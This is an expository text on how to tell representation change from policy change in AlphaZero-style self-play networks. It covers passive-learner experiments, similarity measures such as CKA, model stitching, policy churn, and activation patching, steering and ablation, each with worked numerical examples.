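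If probe results and play without search improved together, we still wouldn't know which came first. Lovering and colleagues have most of what this comparison requires, since they plotted pass rates without search for four networks with two, four or eight layers. In their text, they report that both probe results and play without search improve later than play with search, but they don't compare the first two with each other.

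Even a clear order would not show that one change caused the other. Lovering and colleagues say that they ran no counterfactual study. They don't show, for instance, that when the network fails to recognise a bridge on a particular board, it also plays that board badly. Finding both mistakes on the same boards would be stronger evidence of a link than comparing two curves averaged over many boards, but something else confusing about those boards could still cause both.

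### Representation and play in a loop

In self-play, the network's moves produce the games from which it learns, so representation and play can each be a cause of the other. With hₜ again standing for the layers up to a cut and gₜ for those after it, the main causal connections are:

```
h(t) ---+                            +---> h(t+1)
        |                            |
        +---> play(t) ---> data(t) --+
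        |                            |
g(t) ---+                            +---> g(t+1)
```

Two more connections are missing from the diagram. Training adjusts the existing parameters, so hₜ and gₜ also affect hₜ₊₁ and gₜ₊₁ directly. The gradient reaches the early layers through the later ones, so the current readout influences how the representation changes.

In Hex, a slightly better estimate of which stones connect could lead the program to defend its bridges more often. Bridges would then decide more of its games, and the results would train the network to represent bridges better and the policy head to complete them. This loop can also weaken a skill. In one Gomoku run by Li and colleagues, the program without the tactical module found the correct forced defence by chance in a handful of 271 test positions before training, but in none after 40 rounds. They attribute this to self-play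 giving the program no reason to sample such rare defences.

Play affects the training data in two ways. A different search gives different visit shares for the same position, which Li and colleagues call target teaching, and different moves lead to different positions, which they call trajectory teaching. They propose to separate the two effects by training four networks, one for each combination of two sets of positions and two sets of visit shares, but they have not run this experiment.

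In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested how search during training affects MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. They used seven single-player tasks and 9×9 Go, with scores scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full program gets 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead during training reached a median of 46.7%. Using deeper search only to compute the training targets raised the median to 68.5%, and using search only to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7%. All three versions played without search during testing, so the gains came from what the networks had learned, and better targets and better experience helped by similar amounts.

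With a loop like this, the order in which two curves start to rise says little about what caused what. A small model shows why. Let r stand for how well the network represents bridges and m for how often it plays them correctly, and suppose that early in training each one feeds the other:

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + 0.1 mₜ

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + 0.4 rₜ

If the representation starts at r = 0.01 and play at m = 0, and each counts as improved once it reaches 0.05, play improves at step 9 and the representation at step 13. A researcher would conclude that the new play came first. But the small initial value of r started the process, and if r had no effect on m, the program would never begin to play bridges correctly. If the two coefficients are exchanged and the program starts from m = 0.01 and r = 0, the representation improves at step 9 and play at step 13, so the representation appears to come first even though play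 started the process.

More frequent checkpoints would not fix this, because the order here comes from the strength of the two effects, not from gaps in the measurements. Researchers have to cut a connection to find out what it contributes.

### Training a second learner on the same experience

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained a learner on data that its own play had not generated. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled pairs of young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the animals in control developed adequate vision.

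Ostrovski and colleagues used programs that learn to play single-player Atari games by reinforcement learning, without search. The network estimates the future score for each available action, and the program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. An active learner plays the game and trains on its own experience. A passive learner has the same architecture but different random starting parameters. It trains on the same batches of the active learner's experience in the same order, so its own actions never enter the data.

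The passive learner generally did far worse, even though the active learner succeeded with the same data. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of game states, on average over 57 games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to actions that rarely occur in the data. If the active learner overrates an action, it tries that action, gets a poor result and corrects its estimate. The passive learner never gets this correction, so a few wrong estimates can lead it into situations its training did not cover. Another possible explanation was that the passive learner was training on its own mistaken forecasts of future score. To test this, the researchers gave it the active learner's forecasts as targets instead, which narrowed the gap only slightly.

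In another version, the passive learner started as an exact copy of a trained active learner, which then stopped learning and only supplied new experience. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance collapsed quickly, so different starting parameters can't be the whole reason passive learners fail. Letting the passive learner generate 10–20% of its training data substantially reduced the gap between the two learners, and letting it generate half removed the gap.

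In one experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive learner some of the active learner's early layers and trained only the rest. The more layers the two shared, the better the passive learner did, and it matched the active learner when it trained only the final linear layer. So a passively trained readout was good enough when the representation had been learned actively. This result need not mean that passive learning had damaged the representation in particular, because Ostrovski and colleagues interpret the improvement as the effect of having fewer parameters that can go wrong.

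Later work has mostly confirmed that passive learners do worse. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), even a passive learner that supplied 10% of the shared data did much worse than the active one. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) measured the rank of the learned features, roughly the number of independent directions the activations span. When a copy of a trained network continued to learn passively under either of two alternatives to the standard algorithm, the rank rose while performance fell on most Atari games, so a higher rank doesn't guarantee better play.

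Among later experiments, *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating representation from readout. It uses DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its environment and trains a separate policy on experience imagined by that model. On 31 single-player tasks, including simulated robots and simple video games, passive learners generally did worse than active ones, and 10% self-generated data was usually enough to restore their performance. In one variant, the passive learner's model was identical to the active learner's at every training step, and only its policy learned separately. The performance gap almost disappeared on a hopping task but stayed large on a four-legged robot task. Since the policy acts on the model's internal state, the two learners had the same representation throughout and could still behave very differently.

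All of these passive-learner experiments use single-player tasks, and nobody seems to have published one with an AlphaZero-style program. The effect could well be weaker in such a program, because an Atari learner gets feedback only on the action the player took, while AlphaZero's policy head gets a target for every legal move. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained a passive network to copy all of the active network's outputs, which is closer to AlphaZero's situation, the gap between the two networks shrank greatly and closed in some games.

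In Hex, a researcher could train a second network, from different starting parameters, on the stored games and visit shares of Jones's program. If a probe could detect bridges and the policy head began to complete them at the same stages as in the original, neither change would depend on the network playing its own games. If the probe detected bridges but the policy head kept failing to complete them, the policy head would seem to need training on the network's own mistakes. The stored visit shares would still reflect some of what the original network had learned, because its priors and values guided the search that produced them.

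We couldn't tell from either outcome whether the representation caused the new moves, because the same games would still train both the representation and the moves. But the researcher could now interfere with the second network's representation of bridges as it learns, and its training games would stay the same no matter how badly it then played.

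## How can a change in representation be told apart from a change in policy?

To interfere with a network's representation of bridges, one must first know what counts as a change in that representation. The network's activations can change a great deal without changing any of its moves, and its moves can also change when the activations are identical. Here, "policy" means the prior and excludes search unless the text mentions it.

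### Each can change without the other

Suppose the torso represents a position with two numbers, z = (1, 0), and the policy head multiplies them by the weights w = (2, 0) to get the log-odds of an attacking move over a safe one. The log-odds are w·z = 2, so the attack has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If we rotate the activations by a quarter turn, so that z becomes (0, 1), and rotate the weights the same way, to (0, 2), the log-odds are still 2. They stay the same in every position and for any number of activations, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product. AlphaZero's policy head could undo such a rotation exactly, since it starts with a linear map of the 256 numbers the torso outputs for each square.

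A rotation only rearranges information the network already had. But the torso could also gain a neuron that computes the danger to the king, while every later weight on that neuron stays at zero. The network would then represent new information and still play the same moves.

In the opposite case, the torso stays the same and the head's weights change from (2, 0) to (−2, 0). The attack's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12, although the representation has not changed. Something similar happened in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where two learners shared the same model of a four-legged robot throughout training but behaved very differently.

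Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much of this freedom a two-layer linear network has. The network computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, and its representation of the input x is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation to Qh but leaves the outputs the same, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. Unlike a rotation, Q can stretch some directions and shrink others, so inputs with similar activations can come to have very different ones.

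Braun and colleagues derived a formula for every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task with the least possible error. Most of these solutions allow almost any arrangement of the hidden activations. In one example, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and the activations for the items trace the shape of an elephant.

They describe a representation by the matrix of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. They call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine this matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix differs between equally good solutions. Representations are task-specific in solutions that also minimise the total size of the weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖². The activations in these solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

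AlphaZero's loss also penalises large weights, through the term c‖θ‖², so its representations may be less arbitrary than the elephant example suggests. But the theorem covers two-layer linear networks that have reached the minimum, while AlphaZero's network is deep, nonlinear and still changing. Braun and colleagues show that a network with task-agnostic representations can still perform well on unfamiliar inputs and be robust to noise in its inputs, so neither property rules out such representations, though robustness to noise in the weights does.

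They also tested nonlinear networks that classify handwritten digits. Starting from a trained network with 1,024 hidden neurons, they changed the weights until the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while every training image kept its predicted class. These results show that a network's representations can change while its output stays the same, but not how often this happens in self-play, because the analysis deliberately ignores how training reaches a solution.

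### Measuring a change in policy

To measure how far the policy has moved between two checkpoints, researchers can give both the same positions and compare their priors. If p is the earlier prior and q the later one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in a position is

KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

where the sum runs over the legal moves a. It is 0 if the priors are identical, and large if q gives very little probability to moves that p favoured. Averaging it over many positions gives one number for the pair of checkpoints. A simpler measure is top-move disagreement, the share of positions in which the two checkpoints favour different moves.

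Top-move disagreement and KL divergence can give different results. In a position with two moves, suppose the attack's probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49. The top move changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008 (using natural logarithms). If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60 instead, the top move stays the same, but the divergence is 0.46. Top-move disagreement therefore overstates small shifts between nearly equal moves and misses large changes in confidence, so it makes sense to report both measures.

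Early in training, measurements of change in AlphaZero's chess policy will partly reflect the network learning the rules, unless researchers first discard the illegal moves and rescale the remaining probabilities. The policy head has 4,672 outputs, most of which are illegal moves in any given position. McGrath and colleagues note that the network starts to put most of its probability on legal moves while it trains on random games.

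A change in the value head can alter play with search even if the prior stays the same. Researchers can measure this effect separately by applying the same formulas to the share of search visits each move receives.

### Measuring a change in representation

A probe shows whether one chosen concept has become easier to recover. The probe has to be retrained at every checkpoint, as McGrath and colleagues did. When Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder once and then let the network drift among solutions with identical outputs, the decoder quickly stopped working.

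A rotation can change even a retrained probe's accuracy if the probe is trained with a sparsity penalty. Suppose a single neuron encodes the danger to the king, and a rotation then spreads this information equally over 256 neurons. To recover it, the probe needs 256 weights of 1/16 instead of one weight of 1, so the penalty Σ|wᵢ| rises from 1 to 16. Training may then produce a worse fit, even though the information is just as available to the policy head. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this penalty may be one reason their probes recovered Stockfish's threats score relatively poorly.

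Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole layers without testing for a particular concept. For each of two checkpoints, it builds a table of how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of positions, then correlates the two tables. If the early checkpoint has similar activations for positions with equal material, and the late one for positions with equally exposed kings, the correlation will be low.

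Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced as a similarity index for neural networks, works on a related principle. Let X and Y hold the two checkpoints' activations, with a row for each position and a column for each neuron, and subtract each column's average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. As *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) explains, CKA ignores rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but not other invertible linear maps. This makes it useful for separate training runs, which have no reason to store the same information in the same neurons. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial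 Neural Networks* (2024), it could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random seeds when several earlier measures could not.

CKA is a poor measure of whether a difference in representation matters for play. Suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and we add an eleventh that carries new information. CKA between the old and new layers is √(10/11), or about 0.95, yet a head that gives the new neuron a large enough weight could change every move. If we instead multiply one original neuron's output by ten and divide the head's weight on it by ten, CKA drops to about 0.34, but no move changes.

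CKA can also be high by chance when it is computed on too few positions. If two layers each had 16,384 neurons (as many as AlphaZero's layers) that output independent random numbers, their CKA would be about 0.94 on 1,000 positions and 0.14 on 100,000. Real neurons are correlated, so the effect would usually be smaller, but a high score from a small sample is still weak evidence that two representations are similar. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey, 2026) shows that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists and proposes a related distance that has one.

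Braun and colleagues tested RSA on linear networks with known functions. When the representations were task-agnostic, the RSA correlation between two networks fluctuated unpredictably as the networks drifted, whether or not they computed the same function. The team also used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's, and how well this worked depended mainly on which type of solution each network had. A drop in similarity between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the network has started to compute a different function.

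### Which positions should researchers use?

All of these measures average over positions, and the choice of positions can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a network attacks in 90% of open positions and 10% of closed ones. Early in training, half of the positions in its games are open, so it attacks in 50% of all positions. Later it switches to a quieter first move, and only 20% of its positions are open. It now attacks in 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of positions. Its policy on a fixed set of middlegame positions would not have changed, but someone watching its games would conclude that it had become more cautious.

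A fixed set of positions can also mislead. If many of them no longer occur in the network's games, the policy on those positions may change a lot without affecting play. And if the network has learned to handle a type of position that the set doesn't contain, the measures won't detect that change. The ChessBase positions that McGrath and colleagues used for their probes come from human games, so both problems are possible.

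It is sensible to run both networks on each set of positions from the two checkpoints' games, because comparing each network only on its own positions would mix the change in the network with the change in its games. If the policies differ only on the later checkpoint's positions, for example, the change concerns situations that the earlier network rarely reached.

### Swapping torsos and heads

None of these measures shows whether a new move comes from the torso or the head. Combining the torso of one checkpoint with the head of another is one way to find out. Let the first activation now stand for the chance of a successful attack, and the second for the danger to the player's own king. The early network has z = (1, 0) and w = (2, 0), so it doesn't compute the danger and gives it no weight. The late network has z = (1, 3) and w = (1, −1), so it computes a high danger and counts it against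 the attack.

| Torso | Head | Log-odds of the attack | Probability of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 2 | 0.88 |
| Late | Early | 2 | 0.88 |
| Early | Late | 1 | 0.73 |
| Late | Late | −2 | 0.12 |

The network's move probabilities don't change when it has only the new torso, because the old head doesn't use information about the danger. If it has only the new head, the attack becomes somewhat less likely but remains the top move, because the old torso doesn't represent the danger. The network switches to the safe move only when it has both new parts.

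How much credit each part gets depends on the order of the swaps. If the torso changes first, it contributes nothing, and the head accounts for the whole drop of 4 in the log-odds. If the head changes first, it accounts for 1 and the torso for 3. Writing Δz and Δw for the changes in activations and weights shows why:

change in log-odds = w·Δz + Δw·z + Δw·Δz = 0 − 1 − 3

where w and z are the early values. The last term exists only if both parts change, so it belongs to neither alone. Averaging over the two orders gives the torso 37.5% of the credit, or 40% if we measure the drop in probability instead of log-odds. Neither figure is more correct than the other, and the four results in the table are more informative than any single split.

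Swapping torsos and heads between the old and new networks can also give a clearer answer. If the new torso with the old head already picks the safe move, the new representation was enough to change the choice. If the old torso with the new head picks it, the old representation already contained the information the new policy needed.

But a swap locates the difference between two checkpoints without showing how it arose. Suppose the early torso outputs 0 for the danger in every position. The gradient for the head's weight on the danger is proportional to that output, so the head can't learn to use the danger until the torso computes it. The head's change therefore depended on the torso's, even though swapping the torso first attributes the whole change in play to the head. Training the value head could have led the torso to start computing the danger, but training the policy head couldn't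 have, because its weight on the danger was also 0 and it passed no gradient back to that activation.

The result also depends on where the researcher splits the network. Patching between checkpoints transfers only selected activations, so it allows a finer comparison than swapping a whole torso.

### What if the parts don't fit?

A swap assumes that both checkpoints store the same information in the same places. Suppose the late network has its two activations in the opposite order, so that z = (3, 1) and w = (−1, 1). It still gives the attack a probability of 0.12, but the ordering distorts both swaps. The early head now applies its opportunity weight to the danger activation, so with the late torso it gives the attack a probability of 0.998. The late head with the early torso gives 0.27 instead of 0.73.

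Neighbouring checkpoints from one run may avoid this problem, since the later one inherits the earlier one's parameters. Networks from separate runs will almost certainly have it. The usual solution is model stitching, in which researchers fit a simple map that converts one network's activations into a form the other network's later layers can use. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) presents it as a compromise between connecting the parts directly and retraining the receiving network. For AlphaZero, the map could be a single 256 × 256 matrix applied to each square.

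However, the map can hide a change in the head. Suppose a researcher connects the late torso to the early head and fits the map so that the stitched network plays well. The map could replace the first activation with 0.5z₁ − 0.5z₂, which the early head doubles to get z₁ − z₂, the same quantity the late head computes. The stitched network would then make all of the late network's choices, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the head had never changed, because the map performs the subtraction that the late head performs in the original network.

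There is evidence that stitches fail in this way in practice. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected layers of small image-style networks called ResNets, the same general design as AlphaZero's torso. The combined networks could reach high accuracy even when the sending layer came from much later in its network than the receiving layer did in its own. They suspect that the stitches produced activations different from those the receiving layers normally receive, but with similar results. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that stitches trained on the task can perform well while producing activations far outside the receiving network's normal range.

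As an alternative, that paper examines fitting the map to reproduce the receiving network's own activations on the same positions. This stops the map from learning the task, but the map can then discard something new that the sending torso has learned. In the worked example, the early network's second activation is always 0, so the best map discards the information about danger. Suppose the early head had a weight of −1 on that activation, which had no effect in the early network. A direct swap would give log-odds of 2 − 3 = −1, and the network would choose the safe move. With the fitted map, the log-odds would be 2, and the new representation would seem to make no difference.

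No map can fully solve this, because the early head never had to respond to the danger during training. Its response to the new information may just reflect whatever weights it happened to have. Researchers can at least run some controls:

- Stitch an untrained torso to the trained head, as *Revisiting Model Stitching* does. If the combination plays well, the map is powerful enough to learn the task by itself.
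- Stitch a checkpoint's torso to its own head. Any loss of strength then comes from the fitting procedure.
- Fit the map on positions that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study, so that it can't learn the new move directly.

Good play from the combined network also does not prove that the two representations are equivalent. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that checking only the outputs can miss differences in which inputs produce a given set of activations.

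Nobody seems to have published a torso-and-head swap between checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style program. It would need no new training apart from the map.

### Some changes in policy have no purpose

An explanation of why a network changed its move should account for how often moves change anyway. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, using two programs that learned single-player Atari games by reinforcement learning, without search. They measured the change in policy in each state as half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. Since these programs' policy is to take the action with the highest estimated score, the average over states is the share of states in which the top action changed.

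A single training update changed the top action in about 9% of states for one program and 6% for the other. A typical training run of the first program has ten million updates, so the top action in an average state changes around a million times. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

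Most of these changes don't seem to improve play. In Pong, the top action still changed in about 5% of states per update after performance had stopped improving. In Catch, a small game where the player catches a falling ball with a paddle, the later changes were concentrated in states where several actions were equally good.

To find out why a program's top action changes during training, Schaul and colleagues trained one normally for 50 million frames, then continued under different restrictions. Fixing the learning targets or the source of the training data made little difference to how often the top action changed. Freezing part of the network made it change far less often, but only when a single linear layer was all that could still learn.

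Most of the churn disappeared when the representation was frozen and only a linear readout was learning. This suggests that changes in the deeper layers cause much of the churn, although a linear layer also has fewer parameters and can't change in such complicated ways, which could also reduce churn.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as unexpected changes in a network's outputs for states that were not in the latest training batch. It describes how churn in value estimates and churn in the policy amplify each other.

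We don't know how much churn AlphaZero has. Schaul and colleagues attribute churn to noisy network updates, each of which can affect every state. Updates to AlphaZero's network can also affect every state, but each uses a batch of 4,096 positions, compared with 32 game transitions for the first Atari program. AlphaZero's policy head also learns from the share of visits that the search gives each move. Schaul and colleagues suggest that planning might reduce churn in programs like this, but they left the question to future work.

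Researchers can compare neighbouring checkpoints to estimate how much of an apparent policy change is churn, the routine fluctuation in a network's move choices during training. If the top move differs in 30% of positions between steps 25,000 and 35,000, that looks like a major change in policy. If it also differs in 25% of positions between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, most of the apparent change may be churn. That would leave a much smaller policy change for any new representation from the same period to explain.

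### Two replies to the Ruy Lopez

A policy can also change without becoming better or worse. Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies with the same value as a given one its null space. Chess has a likely example in the Ruy Lopez, the opening that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Black's main replies are 3…a6, the traditional choice, and 3…Nf6, known as the Berlin defence. McGrath and colleagues report the prior for these replies and for 3…Bc5 in four self-play runs, each after a million training steps:

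| Run | 3…a6 | 3…Nf6 | 3…Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Centre | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Right | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Additional | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on 3…Nf6 and two on 3…a6, each putting more than 85% of the probability on its preferred move. McGrath and colleagues don't find this surprising, since there is no major difference between the two moves in chess theory.

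They also repeated their concept probes on a second training run and found that the concepts developed in a very similar way. Together, the two findings would show that networks with the same representations chose different moves only if the two probed runs were among those that chose different replies.

The preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* doesn't establish whether the two probed runs preferred different moves. It identifies those runs as seeds 3 and 1, but its table labels the runs left, centre, right and additional, and nothing in the text connects the two sets of labels. If the seeds are numbered from left to right, which is a plausible guess, then seed 1 preferred 3…a6 and seed 3 preferred 3…Nf6.

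Even if the guess is right, the two networks' representations could still differ in something the probes didn't cover, such as the endgames that often follow the Berlin defence. Similar probe scores mean only that the listed concepts were about equally easy to recover from both networks.

Play could also differ with very little difference in representation. The policy head's prior guides the search it learns from, so a small early preference between two equally good moves could grow through self-play until it dominates.

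A stitching experiment could help decide between these explanations. A researcher would connect the torso from a run that prefers 3…a6 to the head from a run that prefers 3…Nf6, using a map fitted only on positions from other openings. The preference came with the torso if the combined network plays 3…a6, and with the head if it plays 3…Nf6. The reverse combination would show whether the answer is the same when the two runs swap parts.

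## What must an intervention on activations show to count as evidence?

Swapping a whole torso replaces everything the torso computes, so it can't show whether a move depends on one particular concept. To learn whether the policy head uses information about danger to the king, a researcher has to change that information without changing the rest of the activations.

A probe can't show that a network uses a representation to choose its moves, because the probe may rely on information that the network ignores. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates the problem with Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of Othello moves. A probe can predict from the model's activations whether each square is black, white or empty. But the activations might hold only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and used them to compute the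 board. If a researcher edits the activations to turn a black square white, and the model's output changes as expected, that is strong evidence that the model uses information about the board.

### Removing, replacing and adding information

Take again a network with two activations, z₁ for the chance of a successful attack and z₂ for the danger to its own king. Its policy head computes the log-odds of attacking as z₁ − z₂. In a position with z = (1, 3), the log-odds are −2, so the attack has a probability of 0.12 and the network plays a safe move. Suppose z₂ is 0.5 in half of all positions and 3 in the other half.

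Ablation tests whether the network needs z₂ to make its usual choice. There are three common ways to do it:

- Zero ablation sets z₂ to 0.
- Mean ablation sets z₂ to its average over many positions.
- Resampling ablation gives z₂ the value it has in another position, drawn at random, and repeats this many times.

| Ablation | New z₂ | Probability of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.12 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.73 |
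| Mean | 1.75 | 0.32 |
| Resampling | 0.5 or 3 | 0.62 or 0.12 (average 0.37) |

Zero ablation makes the attack the top move, but mean ablation doesn't. The network attacks under zero ablation because 0 represents a safer king than any real position has, rather than an absence of information. The mean, 1.75, never occurs in a real position either. Resampling uses only values that do occur, but it may combine them with a z₁ from a very different position.

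Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. He studied a language model that learned chess by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, not by self-play. Before it names a move, the model computes a series of vectors in place of written reasoning. It normally played a legal move in 61% of positions. Replacing these vectors with random noise of the same size, or with one fixed vector for every position, made no detectable difference, but replacing them with exact zeros cut the figure to 9%. The zeros apparently disrupted the model in some way other than by removing what the vectors contained. A test with zeros alone would have suggested that the model depends heavily on those contents.

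Activation patching compares two positions. Call the position above the clean one, and suppose that in an altered version Black's attackers stand elsewhere, so that z = (2, 0.5). The log-odds are now 1.5, and the network attacks with a probability of 0.82. A patch then works like this:

1. Run the network on the clean position and store z₂.
2. Run it on the altered position, but replace z₂ with the stored value.
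3. Let the later layers compute the move probabilities as usual.

With z = (2, 3), the log-odds are −1, so the danger information is enough to make the network choose the safe move again in the altered position. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the safe move depends on this information. Replacing the clean position's z₂ with the altered position's gives z = (1, 0.5). The attack's probability rises to 0.62, and the network no longer chooses the safe move.

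The patch must cover only part of a layer. Each of AlphaZero's blocks reads only the output of the block before it, so replacing all 16,384 activations after block 10 gives exactly the prior of the position they came from, even in an untrained network. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove this for any set of activations that all the information about the input has to pass through.

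A concept usually lies along a direction that involves many neurons. If v is a unit vector in that direction, patching from position A into position B gives

z′ = z_B + (v·z_A − v·z_B)v

which changes the component along v and nothing at right angles to it.

Steering needs no second position. It adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

z′ = z + αv

A common choice for v is the average activation when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent, so α = 1 adds the typical difference between the two. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests this method on language models with α up to 5. Steering shows only that a representation can influence the move. For example, a policy head might have a weight of −1 on an activation that is 0 in every real position. Steering along that activation would change the move, even though the activation has no effect on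 the move in real positions.

To erase a concept, a researcher removes every component along the directions that carry it. If those directions are the columns of a matrix V, each of unit length and at right angles to the others, then

z′ = z − VVᵀz

Erasing a single direction v from an activation z gives z − (v·z)v. Like ablation, erasing tests whether the network needs the information, and it raises the same problem about setting values to zero. Using z − VVᵀ(z − z̄), where z̄ is the average activation, sets the erased components to their averages instead. Training a new probe on the edited activations is also useful. If that probe can still detect the concept, later layers may be able to detect it too, so an unchanged move would be weak evidence that the network doesn't need the concept.

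### How much of the effect passes through the representation?

Patching also supplies the quantities needed to measure mediation. Let Y(x, m) be the log-odds of the attack when the network runs on position x and the researcher sets the danger activation to m. Let M(x) be the value that the activation takes by itself. For a clean position x and an altered position x′,

total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

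indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

The indirect effect is the result of changing only the danger activation, and the direct effect is the result of changing everything else. In the example, the total effect is 1.5 − (−2) = 3.5, the indirect effect is 0.5 − (−2) = 2.5, and the direct effect is −1 − (−2) = 1. The danger activation therefore accounts for 2.5/3.5, or 71%, of the effect of moving Black's pieces.

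The two parts add up to the total because the log-odds are a simple sum. In probabilities, the total effect is 0.70, but the indirect effect is 0.50 and the direct effect is 0.15. The remaining 0.05 arises only when both parts change. According to a result that Liu and Chen cite, such interactions grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activations, which is a good reason to choose positions that differ as little as possible.

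The share can also exceed 100%. Suppose another altered position removes both the danger and the network's own attacking chances, so that z = (0, 0.5). The total effect is then 1.5, while the indirect effect through danger is still 2.5, or 167% of the total, because the change in z₁ shifts the log-odds by 1 in the opposite direction.

This matters most for methods that learn which direction to patch. The best known is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the output follow a prediction. In one case Tanyel and Ayvaz describe, a small language model had to complete a film review, and patching a single learned direction shifted the log-odds three times as far as replacing the whole input. DAS normally rewards a larger effect, but when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the total effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. A learned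 direction with a larger effect than patching the whole layer is therefore not stronger evidence that the network uses the concept, because the excess may come from how the researcher chose the direction.

### The pinned queen

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* explains why it is difficult to change the board instead of the activations. Its example is a queen in an absolute pin, which can't move away without exposing its own king to check.

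Suppose it is White's turn, with the white king on e1 and the white queen on e4. Black has a rook on e8, defended by the black king on f8, and the e-file is otherwise empty. Black threatens to take the queen. A researcher could remove this threat by moving the queen to d4, where no black piece attacks it. But then the rook gives check along the open file. Most of White's moves become illegal, so the network's choice will probably change whether or not it uses information about the threat.

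Every available edit that removes the threat in such a position also changes something else. Moving the queen away puts the king in check. McGrath and colleagues say this is unavoidable, but a white pawn on e6 would block the rook and leave the king safe. It would also give White an extra pawn and end the pin. Taking the rook off the board would change the material balance even more.

A researcher can instead edit the activations. Suppose a probe has found a direction for "Black can capture the queen", and the researcher shifts the activations along it until the probe classifies the queen as safe. The pieces and legal moves stay the same, and the king is not in check. If the network uses this information, it should give a lower probability to capturing the rook with the queen, because giving up a queen for a rook makes sense mainly when the queen is about to be lost anyway.

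Changing the board shows how the network would play in a different position, while changing its activations shows whether it uses the part of them that seems to encode the concept.

The edited activations don't match any legal position, because they still place the queen in the rook's path but indicate that the rook can't take it. McGrath and colleagues warn that such an edit may push the activations far from those the network normally produces and make its later computation incoherent. A later block might also recompute the threat from the placement of the pieces and undo the edit. So neither a changed move nor an unchanged one proves whether the network uses the concept.

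Researchers can reduce the problem by finding the direction in other positions, where an attacked queen is not pinned and can move without exposing the king. If checks are equally common in positions with and without the threat to the queen, the direction should mostly concern the queen. Researchers could then test it on the pinned queen.

### Ruling out other reasons for a changed move

An edit can change a network's moves simply by damaging it, so the researcher should predict the new move in advance. Suppose an edit changes the top move in 60 out of 100 positions, each with 30 legal moves. If the damaged network picked its new moves at random, the prediction would be right in about two of the 60 cases. In practice, damage will often promote the move the network had ranked second, so a fairer baseline is how often the predicted move was already ranked second.

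Steering offers a further check, because a larger edit should have a larger effect. In the two-activation network, each added unit of danger lowers the log-odds of the attack by 1, and subtracting danger raises them. An edit that merely damaged the network would be more likely to make play worse in both directions. Edits should keep activations within the range that real positions produce. AlphaZero clips the activations after each block to between 0 and 15, so setting one to −2 or 20 creates a state that no position can produce. If the move changes only under such edits, the representation can influence play, but there is no evidence that it normally does.

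The edit may also change an unintended concept. Suppose the directions for "Black can capture the queen" and "White is in check" are unit vectors with a dot product of 0.6. Moving 5 units along the first also shifts the activations 3 units along the second, so the network may be responding to a check that isn't on the board. Subtracting the overlap from the steering direction helps, and probes in later layers can confirm that the information about check stays the same. But some other changes are expected. If the queen becomes safe, for example, the value head's forecast should improve. The researcher therefore needs to state beforehand which concepts should change and which shouldn't.

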